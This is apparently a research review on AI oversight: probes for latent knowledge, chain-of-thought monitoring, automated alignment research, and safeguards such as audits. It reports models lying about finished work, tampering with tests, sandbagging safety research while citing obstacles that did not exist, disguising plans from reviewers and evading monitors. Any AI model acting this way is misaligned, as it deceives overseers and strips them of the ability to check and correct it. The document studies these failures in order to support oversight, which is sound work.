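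There is good reason to think authors can know more than readers. Someone who multiplies two three-hundred-digit primes and publishes the product knows factors that nobody else can find. Likewise, a model that deliberately hid a password leak in a program would know where it was. If the leak were an accident, the model might know no more about it than any careful reader.

Several experiments suggest that models can judge solutions like their own fairly well. In Elasky and colleagues' tests, models that solved 60% to 74% of the problems were right 76% to 91% of the time when they judged solutions. That comparison overstates their ability to judge, because a model that solves 70% of problems would be right 70% of the time if it approved every solution. If the same model is right 85% of the time and never rejects a correct solution, it catches half of its mistakes.

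Solving and judging also seem to draw on a common ability. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training models only to judge their own solutions improved their problem-solving about as much as training them to solve problems. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic trained on true labels quickly became good at classifying solutions. Learning to persuade the judge of the correct verdict was much harder. So the critic could learn to make judgments that a weak supervisor could not easily use.

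Other results suggest that a model's judgment often fails where its work does. The critics' errors in Elasky and colleagues' experiments were mostly approvals of wrong solutions. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well models find errors in written solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst on its own solutions. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, however, so Gemini's errors may have been harder to spot. All three models tested caught errors more easily in the solutions of the weakest, Claude Sonnet 4, so strong models may have trouble catching their own errors.

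Models can also be better at judging answers than at producing them, or the reverse. According to *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models are better at judging whether a given solution is acceptable than at listing every acceptable solution, so the tests they write reject correct alternatives. It also cites a study with the opposite result, in which models were better at writing a check on a program's output than at telling which checks were correct.

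Most of these experiments used mathematics, programming contests or logic puzzles, where success is clearly defined. A better test of Burns and colleagues' claim would use ordinary coding requests, with requirements that no software test covers, and compare the model's judgment of its code with a thorough audit by experts.

Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 lied about having completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples. If "lied" is the right word, the model knew it had failed, which a supervisor would want to know, and did not report it. Burns and colleagues' position would lead one to expect this. But the model may sometimes have believed that it had succeeded.

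### Which safety questions this would cover

The questions an author could answer best concern its own choices. The last column of this table is an inference from the evidence above, not a measured result:

| Question about the million-line program | Would the model have the answer after writing it? |
|---|---|
| Did it leave out part of the task? | Probably, if it noticed the omission |
| Did it alter the tests so that they would pass? | Probably |
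| Did it hide a way for outsiders to get in? | Probably, but it may have been trained or prompted to conceal this |
| Does the code contain a leak that nobody intended? | Only if writing the code involved looking for one |
| Do its ten thousand functions work safely together? | Perhaps not, since it may have judged them one at a time |
| Will the program harm the people who use it? | No, because this partly depends on what people do with it |
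| Is the next AI system scheming? | No, because writing this program reveals little about another system |

The questions about leaks and interactions are computable, so the supervisor would need to have the model search for an answer and then check that answer. Even the first three questions require a reliable readout. If developers used that readout as a reward, it would become another fixed judge that the next model could exploit.

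Answers to the first three questions would also make other checks more useful, since test results mean little if the model may have altered the tests. Developers could get labels for training a readout by telling a model to cheat in places they choose, so that they know the true answers. It isn't clear that such a readout would detect cheating that nobody asked for. When Kenton and colleagues prompted their solver to give wrong answers, it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, because that earned more reward. They consider this a mild test and have left to later work any misbehavior that a model picks up during training.

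## Overseeing what models learn after pretraining

Suppose an AI agent maintains a company's payment system. While testing a change, it finds that the database loses a few records whenever a backup runs. Nobody at the company knows about the fault, and the model's pretraining text didn't imply it, because it comes from how this company connected its machines. Models can also learn new things from users after release and from reinforcement learning, which is how AlphaZero gained its ability without pretraining. An overseer therefore has to find out what a model has learned since pretraining as well as what it knew before.

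### Where the knowledge can sit

The agent's discovery could end up in any of four places:

| Place | What it holds in this example | What an overseer can read | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current context (the text the model is working on) | Test output showing the lost records | All the text, including any written reasoning | A conclusion the model drew but did not write down |
| Saved notes | "No payments during backups" | The whole file | The reason, and the fact that records are already gone |
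| Messages between agents | A request that another agent move the nightly payments | Every message on the channels the developer logs | Other channels, and what the second agent concluded |
| Weights | A tendency to avoid backup times, after training on a month of such sessions | Behavior, and whatever a probe can pick up | Any statement of the fact |

Activations could fill some of these gaps, but computers normally discard them after use, so the overseer has to save them or rerun the same text through the same version of the model.

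When developers train a new version of a model on old sessions, knowledge moves from searchable text into billions of weights. The new version may have learned from thousands of sessions at once, and nobody can easily tell which of them taught it to avoid backups.

### Missing names and missing labels

In the payment example, the overseer could ask whether any records have disappeared, if she thought of it. Her job would be harder if reinforcement learning on thousands of databases had taught the model to predict failures from a mixture of delays and queue lengths that no engineer has described. She could not name that mixture in a question, and the Jacobian lens could not identify it for her because it shows only words. This is the problem of ontology identification, and it may be worse after reinforcement learning than after pretraining. Predicting human text pushes a model toward concepts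 that people use, while a reward for keeping databases running favors any concept that helps with that task. However, a language model starts reinforcement learning with human concepts and may build most of the new ones from them.

She would also have few labeled examples. Suppose she is sure of the answers to five yes-or-no cases, and the model represents a thousand concepts unrelated to her question. Each concept has a 1 in 32 chance of matching all five labels, so about 31 would fit. Twenty labels would almost certainly rule them all out, but there may not be twenty cases of a fault that one agent found last week. With so few labels, the result depends mostly on which concept is most salient to the model, which is likely to be one people often write about.

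### Whether old probes still fit

If an overseer fits a truth probe once, on facts she knows, and reuses it on every later version of the model to avoid collecting new labels, training can break the probe without removing any information from the model. Suppose a model has two activations. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second is always 0. A probe that reads the first activation works perfectly. If training rotates this pattern by 60 degrees, the probe's signal falls by half, and at 90 degrees it falls to zero, although a newly fitted probe would still work perfectly.

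Some probes still work after a model is trained further. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) describes a truth probe fitted on a Llama 2 chat model with seven billion weights and then applied unchanged to a fine-tuned version. The probe's accuracy rose by about 5 points, and its two variants reached 75.2% and 74.5%, compared with 77.7% for the fine-tuned model itself. The fine-tuning seems to have made the model better at judging truth, which is about the most favorable case for a truth probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes can also carry over to distilled models.

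The position a probe reads can matter as much as when it was fitted. *Represented but misread* (2026) used probes for authorship in six model families, before and after post-training. Post-training changed little at the positions of the text itself. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, even newly fitted probes performed worse after post-training in four of the six families, on at least one collection of texts. An overseer who probes only the last position may therefore conclude that the model has lost information that its activations still hold at earlier positions.

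*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studied networks trained on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned on text that left out some of its rules. Fine-tuning suppressed the old behavior quickly, while the representations behind it drifted slowly. If the same holds for large models, a probe trained earlier may still find knowledge, for a period after each round of training, that no longer appears in the model's behavior.

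A probe can also fail when the weights have not changed. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) describes probes fitted on a model's activations under one prompt. They scored between 0.77 and 0.83 under that prompt, on a measure where 1 is perfect, but between 0.16 and 0.73 after the researchers adapted the prompt to the task. Filler of the same length lowered the scores by a similar amount, so part of the failure probably came from the length of the input rather than from how the model did the task. This is a practical problem for monitoring agents with probes, because an agent's context grows by thousands of words as it works.

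Developers can refit the probes as the model changes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes training a model to lower a probe's score for undesired behavior. The researchers warn that a fixed probe can become unreliable during this training, because its score may fall while the behavior continues. They therefore also tested probes updated after every change to the model and probes refitted from scratch. Refitting is feasible for harmful replies, because labeled examples are plentiful. But doing so for something the model discovered by itself requires the labels that the overseer was trying to do without.

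An easier precaution is to test old probes regularly on familiar facts. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits truth probes on 1,600 statements from four datasets, checks them by holding out one dataset at a time, and measures how they drift when applied unchanged to fine-tuned models. Tests on familiar facts can show that a probe has stopped working, but a probe that passes them might still fail on what the model learned recently.

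### What experiments leave behind

The payment agent's discovery is easier to check than knowledge from pretraining because anyone can repeat the test. An experiment has a date, a command, some data and usually some code, so an engineer can run the backup, count the records before and after, and get an answer that does not depend on the agent's honesty or on a probe. Nobody can check a hunch about databases that a model absorbed from a million web pages this way, because there is no particular document or event to go back to.

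The engineer can confirm that the records disappear without knowing why they do. Checking a proof is easier than finding one for the same reason, except that here the check is another observation. Repeating the experiment also supplies the labels that elicitation lacks, since each repetition has a known outcome.

### Claude agents as alignment researchers

The most detailed test of this kind of oversight is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which Anthropic researchers and a collaborator at Berkeley published in August. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that make a smaller model behave better. The ten target failures were sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For deception,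 the agents had to stop a model from asserting things it knows to be false when someone pressures it.

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a literature survey, propose a method, and train the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result. Every attempt started in a fresh session, so an agent could learn from its earlier attempts only through a memory file. It learned from the other agents through a shared forum and a leaderboard. Most of what the agents learned was therefore stored where people can read it.

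Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (trained model's score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The formula resembles the performance gap recovered, but uses a perfect score instead of the strong ceiling. The agents' overall result was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on the third, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is 40% (the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1). If it closes none of the gap on the third, the geometric mean is zero, so an agent gained little by concentrating on whichever benchmark was easiest to improve. The scoring program also rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores on general knowledge, mathematics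 or following instructions.

The leading method beat the untrained model for all ten failures on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When the agents could optimize only one benchmark, the gains did not generalize.

For comparison, 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years spent up to eight hours developing an idea. Each had written a paper on one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, which the researchers implemented and scored in the same way. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the people.

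Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had one attempt and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents' figure is also the highest of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods each got a score with a typical random error of 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high on average. It is safer to conclude that the agents can try far more methods than people can, and that some of those methods are good. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not change how well they did.

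People could check much of this work. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and the system locked the text before any results came in so the agent could not invent a justification afterwards. One Claude monitor read the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data, and another compared the code with the paper. Anyone can read the paper, rerun the code with a new random seed, and see whether the score is similar.

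A later scan of all 1,601 attempts found cheating in 39. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, the agent imitated a benchmark's format in its training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. The researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The methods were mostly familiar. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. The agents largely added knowledge of which variants work on which model. Finding this out took experiments, and rerunning the code can confirm it.

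In an early trial closer to how companies might use such agents, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. The researchers did not test whether any of their gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

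People had already described all ten failures and learned to measure them. Chen and colleagues contrast these failures with research that is hard to supervise, such as eliciting a model's latent knowledge. An agent could not work on that problem by trying to raise its score on a leaderboard, because nobody has the answers to score it against.

### How much written reasoning records

Logs of experiments show what an agent did, and its written reasoning, or chain of thought, may also show why. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that reading this reasoning can catch misbehavior far more effectively than looking only at actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by researchers from several organizations, had argued that this advantage may be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

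OpenAI's documents from September 2026 support the worry about fragility. The *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. In other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI treats monitoring as an additional layer of protection and concludes that it needs ways to audit models that go beyond the chain of thought.

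Part of the change may follow from better pretraining. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that models which predict text better before post-training can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Some architecture changes have the same effect, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes. These two abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they scale. If so, better pretraining would give models more latent answers to elicit but leave supervisors fewer written steps to check.

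According to Fortune (2026), several outside researchers were alarmed by OpenAI's reported use of looped transformers in Astra. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until models reasoned in ways nobody could read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* describes a case from November, quoting OpenAI's finding that Astra did weaker work when OpenAI presented a task as safety research. In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed this, Astra's reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse, and the monitors did not flag it. One OpenAI researcher thought the model probably found the tasks dubious and did not want to refuse openly, and said there was no evidence of a strategy. Researchers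 noticed the problem in Astra's work, where it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist, and then tested for it by comparing Astra's results on matched tasks.

An admission in written reasoning is good evidence of a problem, but a clean transcript may be only weak evidence that there is none. Suppose an agent cuts corners on 5% of tasks. A clean transcript lowers the chance that it cut corners to about 1% if it writes this down four times out of five, but only to about 4% if it does so one time in five.

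Developers themselves can also make the record of a model's reasoning unreliable. If a grader sees the reasoning and rewards it for looking good, the model learns to write reasoning that looks good. OpenAI's training guidelines, published in late September, therefore recommend hiding the reasoning from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

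### Three safeguards and what they would miss

Developers and researchers have proposed several ways to keep track of models that go on learning. These are the main ones:

| Safeguard | What it is good at finding | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logging and replication | Lucky scores, altered results, mistakes in code | Errors that every repetition shares |
| Staged deployment | Failures that appear in ordinary work | Rare failures, and whatever the model learns after the last review |
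| Audits of memory and weights | Notes nobody expected, changes between versions | Concepts nobody can name or label |

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The goal is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls this an aspiration. Its guidelines include storing agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can edit later, but this doesn't ensure that the transcripts are accurate in the first place. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI has since warned that a model could alter evaluation code or give researchers misleading accounts of experiments. The most useful logs would therefore come from the machines that run the experiments, not from the agent's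 own summary.

Repeating a 30-minute training run is easy, but Chen and colleagues expect that some failures will appear only in agents that work for days, and measuring those reliably could take many long runs. Replication also can't detect a wrong assumption that every run shares. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could look compelling and still contain critical errors, even if no AI system were trying to sabotage it. They distinguish this from failing to find a solution, because researchers would know they had failed.

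In staged deployment, a developer gives a model more access in steps. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, internal use by employees, and release. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out, or to contact agents they are meant to be isolated from.

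Limited use finds problems that tests miss. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), employees who used a model built for long tasks ran into failures that no earlier evaluation had covered. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, added monitoring of whole sessions and then restored limited access. A small trial will still miss rare problems. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks, an internal trial of 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of revealing it, while a release that brings a million tasks would produce about a hundred cases. A review before release also covers only the model as it was at the time, so it could not cover the notes that the payment agent would start writing afterwards.

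Audits could cover that later period. An auditor can read an agent's notes and messages, and can run the agent without them to measure how much it relies on them. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on sycophancy. Without the shared forum, the agents' best method closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%, though the researchers ran each setup only once. Weights are harder to audit, because an auditor has to find a piece of knowledge before removing it. An auditor can compare model versions on the same questions, refit probes, and look for unexplained changes in behavior.

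Outside audits have begun on a small scale. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements in November with four organizations, which will receive access to model checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems as each evaluation requires. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine, among other things, whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers. Goodfire will study models' internals during training runs. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Zvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

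Auditors could read every note and test every set of weights and still miss knowledge that is split between the notes and the weights. If a payment agent's notes include the instruction "handle Fridays the usual way", the words are harmless, and only the weights determine what the usual way is. To find out, an auditor would have to watch the agent on a Friday or in a realistic simulation of one.

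Audits and benchmarks also need someone to decide what to look for. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast new failures. It would learn by predicting each past generation of models' failures from what developers knew about the generation before. That might reveal failures that grow gradually across generations, but the forecaster would have no examples to learn from for new kinds of failure.
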